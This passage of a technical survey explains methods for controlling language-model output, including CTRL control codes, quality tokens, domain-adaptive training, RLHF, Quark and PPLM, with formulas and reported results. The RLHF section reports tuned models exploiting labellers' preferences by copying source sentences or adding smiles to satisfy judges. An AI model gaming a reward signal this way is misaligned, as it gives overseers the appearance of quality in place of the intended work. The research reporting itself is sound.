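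The ranking can also change with a single full stop. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources are r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop they are r/eli5 (where people ask for simple explanations), r/science and r/unpopularopinion, and r/conspiracy drops out. The chain rule suggests why. If the full stop is a token of its own, adding it multiplies each source's score by one extra factor:

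$$p(x\,\text{"."}\mid c)=p(x\mid c)\;p(\text{"."}\mid x,c)$$

The ranking then changes only because the sentence is more likely to end there in some sources than in others. A flat assertion fits r/conspiracy, while a post in a forum for explanations might well continue with "a lie that…" or a question mark. Keskar and colleagues warn against using the ranking to judge whether a statement is true. GeDi later built on the same inversion, applying it to every candidate token during generation.

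### Are control codes worth a training run?

The main argument for control codes is that the model learns $p(x\mid a)$ directly. If the training text labelled with a code is a fair sample of the writing you want, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of that writing exactly. This method needs no attribute model, and the only overhead at generation time is the one token the code takes up in the context window.

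Developers have to choose the control codes before training. In *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, Zandie and Mahoor (2021) acknowledge that conditional training is stable and produces high-quality text, but object that building a dataset with the wanted feature takes a great deal of work and that the resulting model can follow only the codes in that dataset. Training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips.

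A control code also reproduces the other features that its source texts share. CTRL has no code for a positive tone. The nearest is the code for a five-star Amazon review, which tends to produce first-person text about products, with a rating attached. A user who wants a cheerful paragraph about a parliamentary debate can ask for Politics or for five stars, but no training example combines the two. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that the model reproduces the cultural associations of its sources and cannot judge them.

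Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, added new codes to the already trained CTRL in only about five days on a single graphics processor. Their codes combine a topic, a stance and an aspect. For example, "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" produced a sentence claiming that people who live near nuclear plants have a higher risk of cancer. The 1.6 million training sentences came from web pages and Reddit comments, and classifiers rather than people assigned the codes. The classifier that separated arguments for a topic from arguments against it had an F1 score of 0.77 (1 would be perfect), so many training sentences presumably had the wrong stance. The first argument after a code usually came out very short because the model treated the code as the start of a sentence. Adding a full stop or colon after the code fixed this.

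Control codes don't depend on CTRL's architecture either. In *PatentTransformer-2*, Lee and Hsiang (2020) trained the two smaller sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on US patents, with tags that mark titles, abstracts and claims and the step from one to another. They fed the tags in as ordinary tokens. A user can have the model complete a title from a few words, then write an abstract that fits the title, and so on to the claims. The larger sizes didn't fit in the memory of the free hardware that Lee and Hsiang used.

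### Quality tokens

When a control code names a source, the text it produces takes on that source's habits. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead labelled each sentence by its quality, regardless of its source, with one token for good and one for bad. An automatic scorer $R$ rated every sentence $x^i$ in the training data. The sentence got the good token if $R(x^i)$ reached a threshold $t$, and the bad token otherwise, so one document could contain both tokens. At generation time, Korbak and colleagues put the good token first. They found that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

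Training on the bad sentences can still be useful because a toxic comment also contains grammar, facts and vocabulary. The model can learn these while associating the toxicity with the bad token.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens and tested three attributes: toxicity, personal information such as email addresses, and violations of Python's standard style guide. Across 4,096 samples from each model, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with quality tokens, about 13 times lower. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect the classifier's peculiarities.

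Quality tokens lose much of their benefit if they are introduced late in training. Korbak and colleagues also trained models the ordinary way for the first half or nine-tenths of training, then used quality tokens for the rest. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with tokens in the second half, and 0.0023 with tokens in the last tenth. The difference was larger when the researchers had another language model write prompts designed to draw out personal information, with each round building on the most successful prompts so far. The model trained with tokens throughout took ten rounds to reach the level that a late-trained model reached after one.

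Even so, every model's scores kept rising over the ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. The model with quality tokens lost little ability on ordinary text, and was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage. It did worse than the ordinary model on programming problems, where removing badly styled code from the training data worked better. The samples were also somewhat less varied.

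Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that because quality tokens appear throughout the training text, the model learns to generate them too, and could produce a bad token halfway through a passage. Setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation prevented this for toxicity and personal information. Adding the tokens to a finished model requires enlarging its vocabulary. Each new token's vector starts as the average of the existing token vectors plus a little random noise.

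Quality tokens address the objection about sources fairly well, since good and bad sentences now come from the same documents and differ mainly in the attribute. They still require choosing the attribute in advance. The amount of training needed also becomes a bigger problem, because adding tokens to an existing model takes less training than including them from the start but works less well.

### Continued training on wanted text

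Most people who wanted to control GPT-2 already had a trained model and couldn't start again. The simplest thing they could do was to continue training on text that has the attribute. If $D_a$ is a collection of such text, the loss is the one GPT-2 started with:

$$\mathcal{L}(D_a)=-\sum_{x\in D_a}\log p_\theta(x)$$

The baseline usually called DAPT, for domain-adaptive pretraining, continues a model's pretraining and changes only the data. The method comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), which trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, for 12,500 further steps on each domain. Later papers used the name for GPT-2 models trained further on, for example, non-toxic text.

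DAPT has the same weakness as a control code that names a text's source. After training on restaurant reviews, GPT-2 is more likely to praise food, but also more likely to mention food at all. The loss does not separate the intended attribute from the collection's other features, so the only protection is a collection that varies in everything except that attribute. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, consider such data difficult or even impossible to collect for properties like the absence of toxicity. They also note that a model can overfit to the new text and lose some of its general ability.

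DAPT also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Korbak and colleagues tested a similar method, filtering, which removes documents with bad scores and trains on the rest. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content on all three attributes. But on two of them, personal information and Python style, its predictions were also the furthest from those of GPT-3, a much larger model which they used as a standard of general ability. With the same raw data, quality tokens gave a better balance between reducing unwanted content and preserving general ability, apparently because the model could still learn from the sentences that filtering removes.

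Users of a DAPT model can't adjust the strength of control when they generate text. Longer training pushes the model further towards the collection, but the length of training is fixed beforehand.

### Reinforcement learning from human preferences

Sometimes no suitable collection of text exists, but people can recognise the attribute when they see it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used people's judgements to tune the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with a two-stage method.

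First, people read the start of a passage with four continuations by GPT-2 and pick the best. A reward model, which is a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then learns to predict these choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for continuation $y$ of passage $x$, the predicted probability that a person picks option $b$ is:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

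For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first option a 61% chance. Training raises the probability of the options that people chose.

In the second stage, GPT-2 generates continuations, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely. To keep the text coherent, Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, much as Ajwani and colleagues later did with soft prompts. With $\rho$ for the original GPT-2 and $\pi$ for the tuned one, the quantity to maximise is:

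$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is close to the general Bayes formula for controlled generation. If the reward is the logarithm of an attribute model's score $p(a\mid y)$, then $\beta=1$ gives exactly $\rho(y\mid x)\,p(a\mid y)$. A smaller $\beta$ raises the attribute score to a higher power. The result depends heavily on $\beta$ for the three invented continuations of "The chicken" used earlier.

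| Continuation | Original GPT-2 | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is out on the grill" | 0.900 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "was delicious" | 0.099 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "wonderful wonderful wonderful" | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

At $\beta=0.2$ the model almost always gives the sensible positive answer. At $\beta=0.01$ the third line's slightly higher attribute score (0.99 against 0.90) outweighs its unnatural wording.

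Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on passages from novels, asking for 24-token continuations that were either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books in the ordinary way. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, a majority of three judges preferred the tuned model's text to the original's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference. They also trained a version rewarded by a classifier of Amazon reviews, but judges preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. This supports the worry that an attribute learned from one source, such as product reviews, is a poor substitute for what people mean by it elsewhere.

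The samples suggest how the model achieved this. In one prompt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 continued mostly with dialogue, while in all three published continuations from the tuned model, somebody at the counter smiles. This fits the request, but it also suggests that the model learned one reliable way to satisfy the judges.

The judgements were noisy. On the sentiment task, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers only 38% of the time; guessing would give 25%. The labellers who judged the results came from the same company as those whose choices had trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues caution that good scores from them don't prove that the model learned the intended quality.

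For summaries, the reward model learned roughly what busy labellers approve of, although the researchers had wanted good summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, GPT-2 copied most of its sentences whole from the source, 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They had been instructed to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copied text is also quick.

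Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM's control of sentiment with that of a GPT-2 tuned in this way. Training each model takes two million sampled continuations. Like DAPT, it produces a single model with a fixed degree of control, since $\beta$ is applied during training.

### Quark: reward tokens learned from the model's own samples

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, combines control codes with learning from rewards. It starts with an ordinary GPT-2, a set of prompts, and any scorer that can rate a finished text. Lu and colleagues then repeat three steps:

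1. Sample continuations from the current model, score them, and add them to a growing pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into equal groups, usually five. Each group gets its own reward token, $r_1$ for the worst and $r_5$ for the best.
3. Train the model to predict each continuation $y$ from its prompt $x$ and its reward token.

After the first round, sampling always uses the best reward token, so the current model generates the kind of continuation it has learned to associate with high scores. This generally raises the scores in the pool, and text in the top group in one round may be only average a few rounds later. At test time, the user puts $r_5$ before the prompt.

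The training objective for group $k$ is the usual log-probability with a penalty for drifting from the original model $p_0$:

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Quark computes it exactly, over the whole vocabulary at every token, whereas Ziegler and colleagues estimate it from the sampled text. Lu and colleagues found that the exact version gave lower perplexity than the estimate. Unlike PPO, Quark also doesn't need a second network to stabilise training.

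Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Large, and several tested the method with one part removed. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group of samples, toxicity fell even further than with the full method, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and Dist-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The model had apparently overfitted to a narrow set of safe texts, whereas training on all five groups kept its text varied. Korbak and colleagues' results with quality tokens in pretraining also suggest that a model benefits from seeing unwanted text if that text is marked as unwanted. Dropping the reward tokens and training on the best samples also made the results worse.

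Lu and colleagues also used Quark with a scorer that rewards variety, to reduce the smallest GPT-2's repetition, the problem CTRL's sampling penalty was meant to suppress. When the most likely token was chosen at every step, 69% of the two-word sequences in GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia articles were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40%. Another training method, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reduced it to 24%, and the two together reduced it to 19%. Human judges rated the fluency of the combination at 3.92, compared with 1.89 for the ordinary model.

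Unlike DAPT and PPO, reward tokens let a single model produce text at several levels of the attribute. A developer who releases the model can also delete the vectors for the worst tokens, a crude safety measure that prevents anyone from requesting toxic text by that route. The scorer remains the weak point because, for sentiment and toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained Quark with the same classifiers that later graded it, while most of its rivals were not trained with them. This gives Quark an advantage on the automatic measures, so the paper's human comparisons are more informative.

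## PPLM: steering with an attribute model and gradients

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) applies a scorer, called an attribute model, during generation and leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged. A user can therefore swap or combine attribute models from one passage to the next. Quark uses its scorer to train GPT-2, so every new scorer requires another training run. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 medium with several attribute models.

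PPLM changes GPT-2's key-value cache while the model runs, so it is itself an activation-level controller, even though later papers often use it as a baseline for such controllers. It computes a new edit for every token, whereas many of its successors add a fixed vector to the activations.

### One generation step

Let $H_t$ be the cache, which holds the keys and values of every layer for the text so far, and let $x_t$ be the latest token. An ordinary step of GPT-2 is:

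$$o_{t+1},\,H_{t+1}=\mathrm{LM}(x_t,H_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}(W o_{t+1})$$

The vector $o_{t+1}$ is the output of the last layer, and the matrix $W$ turns it into one logit per token in the vocabulary. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta H_t$ to the cache before it samples the next token. The correction starts at zero, and PPLM builds it up as follows:

1. GPT-2 runs forward with the cache $H_t+\Delta H_t$ and produces next-token probabilities.
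2. The attribute model uses the result to estimate $\log p(a\mid x)$, which measures how well the text shows the attribute.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the cache would affect that score.
4. PPLM moves $\Delta H_t$ a small distance in the direction that raises the score.
5. Steps 1 to 4 run three to ten times in total.
6. GPT-2 runs forward again with the corrected cache. PPLM mixes the new probabilities with the original ones and samples the next token.

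If $g$ is the gradient from step 3 and $\lVert g\rVert$ its length, the update in step 4 is:

$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}}=\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the main control-strength setting, and at $\alpha=0$ the model is plain GPT-2. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how much the steepness of the gradient affects the size of the update. For example, if the cache held only two numbers and the gradient were (3, 4), which has length 5, then $\alpha=0.03$ and $\gamma=1$ would give an update of (0.018, 0.024), which has length 0.03. With $\gamma=1$, every update has that length, however steep the gradient. With $\gamma=0$ the update in this example would be five times as long, and with $\gamma=1.5$ it would be less than half as long. PPLM does this scaling separately for each layer.

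Dathathri and colleagues describe PPLM's edits to the cache as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". When the attribute is a topic, PPLM edits the cache for only the five most recent tokens, or about 246,000 numbers in GPT-2 medium, because the researchers found that this made the text more fluent. For sentiment, it edits the whole cache.

### A word list as the attribute model

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words that suggest a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words $w_1,\dots,w_k$ as the next token:

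$$\log p(a\mid x)=\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{t+1}[w_i]\Big)$$

If "research" has a probability of 0.02, "science" 0.01 and "experiment" 0.005, the sum is 0.035 and the score, its natural log, is −3.35. An update that raised the sum to 0.12 would raise the score to −2.12. The gradient weights each word by its share of the sum, so "research" gets 57% of the weight. PPLM therefore tends to favour listed words that already fit the sentence.

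Dathathri and colleagues took their lists from a website of vocabulary lists. The one for Space has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

Raising the probability of listed words also makes related words more likely. In a Science sample that begins "The issue focused", the words "question" and "philosophers" appear before "laws", the first word from the list. This is plausibly an advantage of editing activations, because a change in the cache can affect every word that GPT-2 associates with the topic. Multiplying only the final probabilities of listed words would not directly make "philosophers" more likely.

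But the word list doesn't distinguish between different senses of a word. When PPLM had to continue "The pizza" on the topic of Space, it wrote about a restaurant's seating space and then repeated "space" until the sentence stopped making sense, presumably with a high score throughout.

A passage about science also doesn't need a listed word at every position, yet the formula rewards one at each step. Dathathri and colleagues therefore divide by the largest gradient length so far in the passage instead of the current length, so PPLM pushes less where a listed word would be hard to fit in. For example, if the largest length so far is 10 and the current length is 2, then with $\gamma=1$ the update is a fifth of its full size.

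### A classifier as the attribute model

Sentiment is harder to capture with a list of words, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier for it. Its input is the average of GPT-2's output vectors over all the tokens. They trained it on SST-5, a set of film review sentences labeled in five classes from very negative to very positive. With 1,024 numbers per vector and five classes, the classifier has 5,125 trainable parameters.

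An attribute model this small can be fairly inaccurate and still useful. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. The SST-5 classifier used for steering had an F1 score of only 47 out of 100 on new sentences, while the best system at the time had 55.5. PPLM still raised the share of negative replies from 19% to 52%, according to a separate classifier. An attribute model can also work to some extent on subjects outside its training data, since Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier trained on film reviews to steer passages about potatoes and lakes.

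The classifier has to take the next token into account, because the update is meant to change that token. But GPT-2 hasn't generated it yet, and sampling one would block the gradient. A tiny change in the cache would usually leave the sampled token unchanged and occasionally replace it with another, so the score would stay constant or jump instead of changing smoothly.

PPLM gets around this by feeding forward the expected embedding, the average of all the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the only options after "The chicken was" are "delicious", with the vector (1, 0) and a probability of 0.6, and "raw", with the vector (0, 1) and a probability of 0.4. The expected embedding is (0.6, 0.4). If an update raises the probability of "delicious" to 0.61, the embedding moves to (0.61, 0.39), and the classifier's score changes smoothly with it. GPT-2 processes the expected embedding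 as if it were the next token's vector, and the classifier includes the resulting output vector in its average.

No real token has the vector (0.6, 0.4), so the score is a biased estimate of the one the classifier would give an actual continuation. Dathathri and colleagues considered two standard techniques for getting gradients through random choices, but expected both to slow convergence.

PPLM also looks only one token ahead. It can make "delicious" more likely as the next word, but it has no way to favor a neutral word that would lead to praise three words later.

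PPLM can combine several attribute models. Independent probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and PPLM can follow the gradient of a weighted sum of these logarithms. Dathathri and colleagues combined word lists for winter, politics and kitchens with a positive tone. Reversing the gradient steers text away from an attribute, which they used to avoid toxic text. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, express "not electrical" by multiplying by one minus the classifier's probability of "electrical".

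### Two guards on fluency

A word list's score is highest when all the probability goes to listed words at every step. Maximizing the score therefore leads to repetitive text, and a better search would only find it sooner. PPLM guards against this in two ways, both of which use the unmodified GPT-2.

Before computing the gradient, PPLM adds a penalty to the attribute objective. The penalty is the KL divergence between the modified and original next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.01. The two sets of probabilities are identical at the first update, so the penalty only affects the gradient from the second update onward.

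If an update raises a topical word's probability from 0.02 to 0.20 and scales all other words down by the same factor, the score of a list containing just that word rises by 2.3. The KL divergence is at most 0.3, so with a weight of 0.01 the penalty is at most 0.003, which hardly restrains such a change. The penalty's main effect is probably to favour edits that disturb the other words least, among those that help the attribute equally.

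The second guard is geometric fusion. After the last update, PPLM combines the modified probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones $p$ and rescales the result to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{final}}(w)\;\propto\;\tilde p(w)^{\gamma_{gm}}\,p(w)^{1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

The weight $\gamma_{gm}$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. The formula has the same form as PREADD's, with the modified cache in place of the prompt. With a weight of 0.9, it gives the topical word above $0.20^{0.9}\times0.02^{0.1}\approx0.159$, or 0.163 after rescaling, so most of the increase from 0.02 to 0.20 remains.

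Fusion lowers a word's probability more sharply when GPT-2 originally gave it almost none. If the update raised a nonsensical token from 0.000001 to 0.01, fusion would bring it down to about 0.004, a reduction of 60% compared with about 20% for the topical word. This is still a weak safeguard, because 0.004 is thousands of times the original probability. Top-k sampling then removes many such tokens completely.

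### What each part contributes

An attribute model can also rank finished passages. Dathathri and colleagues generated ten at a time, discarded those whose average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 was too low, and ranked the rest by attribute score. They tested this reranking and the cache updates separately and together to measure the effect of each. Annotators saw passages in pairs without knowing which method produced them, and could say that both or neither showed the attribute. Each variant produced 420 passages for topic and 90 for sentiment.

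| Variant | On topic | Fluency (1–5) | Right sentiment | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Cache updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The paper's text swaps the table's first two topic figures, listing 15.8% for plain GPT-2 and 11.1% for reranking. The table is right, because the paper's results for individual topics average about 11% for plain GPT-2 and 16% for reranking.

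For topic control, the cache updates account for nearly all of the improvement and make the text slightly less fluent. For sentiment control, reranking alone did about as well as the updates alone, and its text was much more fluent. Their scores differed by two points, which means little with 90 passages. If you only want to change the sentiment and can use just one of the two methods, generating ten passages and keeping the best is the better choice. It also needs no access to GPT-2's activations if the scorer is a separate classifier.

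Reranking and gradient updates work best together. Reranking added 22.2 points to plain GPT-2 but 34.1 points to the model with updates, presumably because more of the passages in each batch were suitable. Discarding repetitive passages may also explain why fluency recovered from 2.79 to 3.29, though this is still below plain GPT-2's score.

A separate sentiment classifier, trained on IMDB film reviews, ranked the variants in a similar order but with smaller gaps (52.2%, 62.2%, 64.4% and 78.8%). It had to label every text positive or negative, with no "neither" option, which helps explain why plain GPT-2 scored about 50% with the classifier but 19% with human raters.

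Dathathri and colleagues also trained an attribute model to recognise clickbait, the style of headlines written to attract clicks. The cache updates alone didn't help. Judges found the style in 36.3% of plain passages and 33.3% of those with updates, while fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85. Reranking alone reached 48.9%, and both together reached 60.7%. Each variant had only 45 passages, but the result is further evidence that the updates depend on reranking when the attribute is a style.

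### Why reranking helps sentiment but not topic

Reranking can only choose from the passages GPT-2 already produces. Dathathri and colleagues say it helps with sentiment because passages with the desired sentiment are fairly common to begin with. That fits the results for negative sentiment, where reranking raised the share of negative passages from 34.8% for plain GPT-2 to 54.8%.

It doesn't fit the positive half. Only 3.7% of plain passages qualified as positive, which is lower than the average for topics, but reranking raised the share to 28.1%. If each passage has a 3.7% chance of being positive, a batch of ten contains at least one positive passage about 31% of the time. The classifier apparently found a positive passage in most of the batches that had one.

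The experiments also differed in how many passages the researchers kept out of each ten, which probably matters. For sentiment, they kept only the best one, so one suitable passage was enough. For topic, they kept the best three. Ten plain passages contain about 1.1 on-topic ones on average, so even perfect ranking could have made only about 37% of the selected passages on-topic.

The figure of 15.8% is well below that, so the word list must also be a poor way to score finished passages. It adds up the probabilities of certain words regardless of how they are used, so a passage can score well for mentioning the "space" in a restaurant. The sentiment classifier instead bases its score on GPT-2's output vectors for the whole text. Cache updates can get around the shortage of on-topic passages because they change what GPT-2 produces.

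### Settings and their limits

PPLM has many settings, and the best values depend on the attribute.

| Setting | Topic | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent $\gamma$ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion weight | 0.9 (Religion: 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Passages per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |
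| Minimum average Dist score | 0.85 | 0.9 | None |

A user may also have to choose how many past tokens to edit and when to stop editing. Most of these choices affect both the strength of the attribute and the quality of the text, so they are hard to tune one at a time.

Dathathri and colleagues illustrate the effect of the step size with the opening "The potato" and the topic Science. At 0.001 the text is an ordinary encyclopedia entry about a food plant. At 0.01 it mentions researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discusses electrons and molecular structure without making much sense. At 0.05, only five times the usual setting, it begins normally and then repeats "experiment" over and over.

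The safe range of step sizes also varies between passages. In this series, the sample at 0.03 is fluent, but in another example with the same opening, topic and step size, PPLM fell into repeating "experiment" as well. Editing the cache for only the first 20 tokens fixed this. The text then described the potato chip experiment in normal sentences, which suggests that a passage can stay on topic after PPLM stops steering it.

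Unlikely requests, such as continuing "The chicken" with military content or "My dog died" in a positive tone, need stronger settings. For these, the researchers raised the step size to two or three times the usual value, and they describe control as easy even then. The samples follow the requests, but some are repetitive, as you'd expect so close to the limit. A passage about a lake house on the topic of Politics ends by repeating "tax", "assessed" and "property".

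Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates on DialoGPT. When both were high, the replies lost fluency. The range of settings that gave fluent text with the right attribute was smaller for negative replies than for positive ones. DialoGPT's replies already tend to be positive, which Madotto and colleagues attribute to the removal of toxic replies from its training data. A negative reply therefore has to move further from what the model would normally write. *GeDi* (2020), which introduced a rival method that reweights token probabilities, similarly found that PPLM sometimes struggled to continue a long positive prompt negatively. One sample had a mixed tone.

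Control also varies widely between topics. With both updates and reranking, the share of on-topic passages ranged from 27.2% for Military to 69.4% for Politics.

| Topic | Plain GPT-2 | PPLM with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 4.4% | 27.2% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 40.6% |
| Space | 7.2% | 45.0% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 54.2% |
| Science | 24.4% | 61.7% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 64.4% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 69.4% |

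How often GPT-2 writes about each topic without steering explains only part of the difference, because Military and Religion start from almost the same level and finish 27 points apart. The Military list has well over 100 words, many of them common in other contexts, such as "company", "leave" and "general", so PPLM can raise the list's total probability without writing about the military. But the Religion list also has ambiguous words, including "balance" and "control", so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the gap either. Trying a list seems to be the only reliable way to find out how well it will work.

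### Computing cost

PPLM's greatest practical weakness is its speed. With the sentiment settings, each token requires ten updates. Each update needs one forward pass to get the next-token probabilities, another to process the expected embedding, and a backward pass through both. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass it retraces. Each update therefore takes about as much computation as six forward passes, and each token about as much as sixty, compared with one for plain GPT-2. Reranking multiplies the total computation by ten, although a graphics processor can generate the ten passages in parallel.

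Madotto and colleagues measured 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM on DialoGPT, using one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, a 20-token reply takes almost 50 minutes. A version of DialoGPT trained to produce the same attributes, with no gradient steps during generation, took 0.123 seconds per token, about 1,200 times faster. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) reports the same figures from the same experiment.

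The number of passes doesn't explain such a large gap, so the figure may partly reflect the particular implementation or hardware. *GeDi* reports a smaller gap, with its own method running 30 times faster than PPLM. Since GeDi also does extra work for each token, PPLM's slowdown relative to plain GPT-2 would be somewhat more than 30-fold. At either speed, PPLM is usable for writing passages offline but hardly for conversation.

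Madotto and colleagues built a faster version of DialoGPT that runs PPLM only once, to create training data. They used PPLM to generate replies with each attribute, then trained adapters on these replies. The adapters added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters per attribute.

The adapters outperformed PPLM, the method used to train them. Separate classifiers detected the right attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies, compared with 49.5% for PPLM and 32.9% for DialoGPT alone. Perplexity was also lower than PPLM's (41.6 against 45.9), and human judges found the adapters' replies more consistent with the attribute. But the replies were less varied, with a Dist-1 of 0.17 instead of 0.24, and relied heavily on a few words such as "horrible" and "wonderful". Adapters also lose PPLM's main advantage, because each new attribute again requires a training run.

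Rewriting an existing text can take even more gradient steps. Madaan and colleagues applied the same idea to BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input. Their system changes the activations just before the output so that the copy gains a requested attribute. In one example, the attribute was a mention of a place, and the system added a group of friends in Brisbane to a review about renting bad films. This took about 100 gradient steps, compared with the ten or so that they say PPLM usually takes.

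### Gradient search on sparse features

Most later methods for controlling activations replaced the gradient search with vectors computed in advance. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, return to gradient search in a different form. They are concerned that a single direction in a model's activations often mixes several properties, so pushing towards one also changes others.

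This method edits queries, the vectors that each layer compares with the stored keys to decide how much attention each past token gets. It therefore changes which parts of the cache the model draws on, while PPLM changes what the cache contains. Before editing the queries, the method converts them into sparse features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express a vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each number in the list is meant to represent something more specific than a number in the query does.

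The search works on the list of features, $z$. For each attribute $k$, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas average the features of example texts to get a prototype $c_k$. They then turn the squared distances from $z$ to the prototypes into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid z)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

If the squared distance to the requested prototype is 4 and the squared distance to the only other prototype is 2, the requested attribute has a probability of 0.12. If the squared distances change to 2 and 3, the probability rises to 0.73. The model first writes a complete draft response, and the method computes the starting features from it. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the requested attribute until the gradient is almost zero. Finally, the autoencoder turns the features back into queries, and the model continues its computation from that layer.

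This search is much cheaper than PPLM's. For a requested attribute $T$, the gradient is:

$$\nabla_z\log P(T\mid z)=2\Big(c_T-\sum_j P(j\mid z)\,c_j\Big)$$

The gradient depends only on the features and the prototypes, so computing it requires no backward pass through the language model. The method is close to using a fixed steering vector. With only two attributes, the gradient always points from one prototype to the other, and only the length of the step depends on the text. With three or more, the direction can also vary.

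The most demanding test asked models to write a path through a grid from a start to a goal without entering a wall. The path had to be the shortest, the safest (with the fewest cells next to walls) or as long as possible, and a program checked the answers. The models were modern ones that had already learned to follow instructions, and Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas first fine-tuned them on the task. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the safest path:

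| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 3.7% |
| Fixed vector added to the layer outputs | 4.2% |
| Fixed vector in the sparse query features | 14.2% |
| Gradient search on ordinary queries | 14.8% |
| Gradient search on sparse query features | 15.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from editing the queries. Gradient search scores one point higher than a fixed vector, and sparse features add another 0.4 points. With about 3,000 test grids, differences this small could be due to chance, although the full method also came first on this task with the two other models.

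In a second test, the model had to write feedback on programming exercises at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. It tended to write at the "evaluate" level whatever the request. Two language models judged the results. Gradient search on sparse features produced the requested level in 25% of cases according to one judge and 27% according to the other, while both judges gave 21% when the search used ordinary queries. Choosing a level at random would be right about 17% of the time.

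Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried penalizing movement away from the original features, which resembles PPLM's KL penalty. This made the feedback collapse almost entirely to the "evaluate" level, because the search could no longer reach the more distant prototypes. A penalty that keeps the output close to the original model also preserves that model's tendencies, so its weight needs as much care here as in PPLM.

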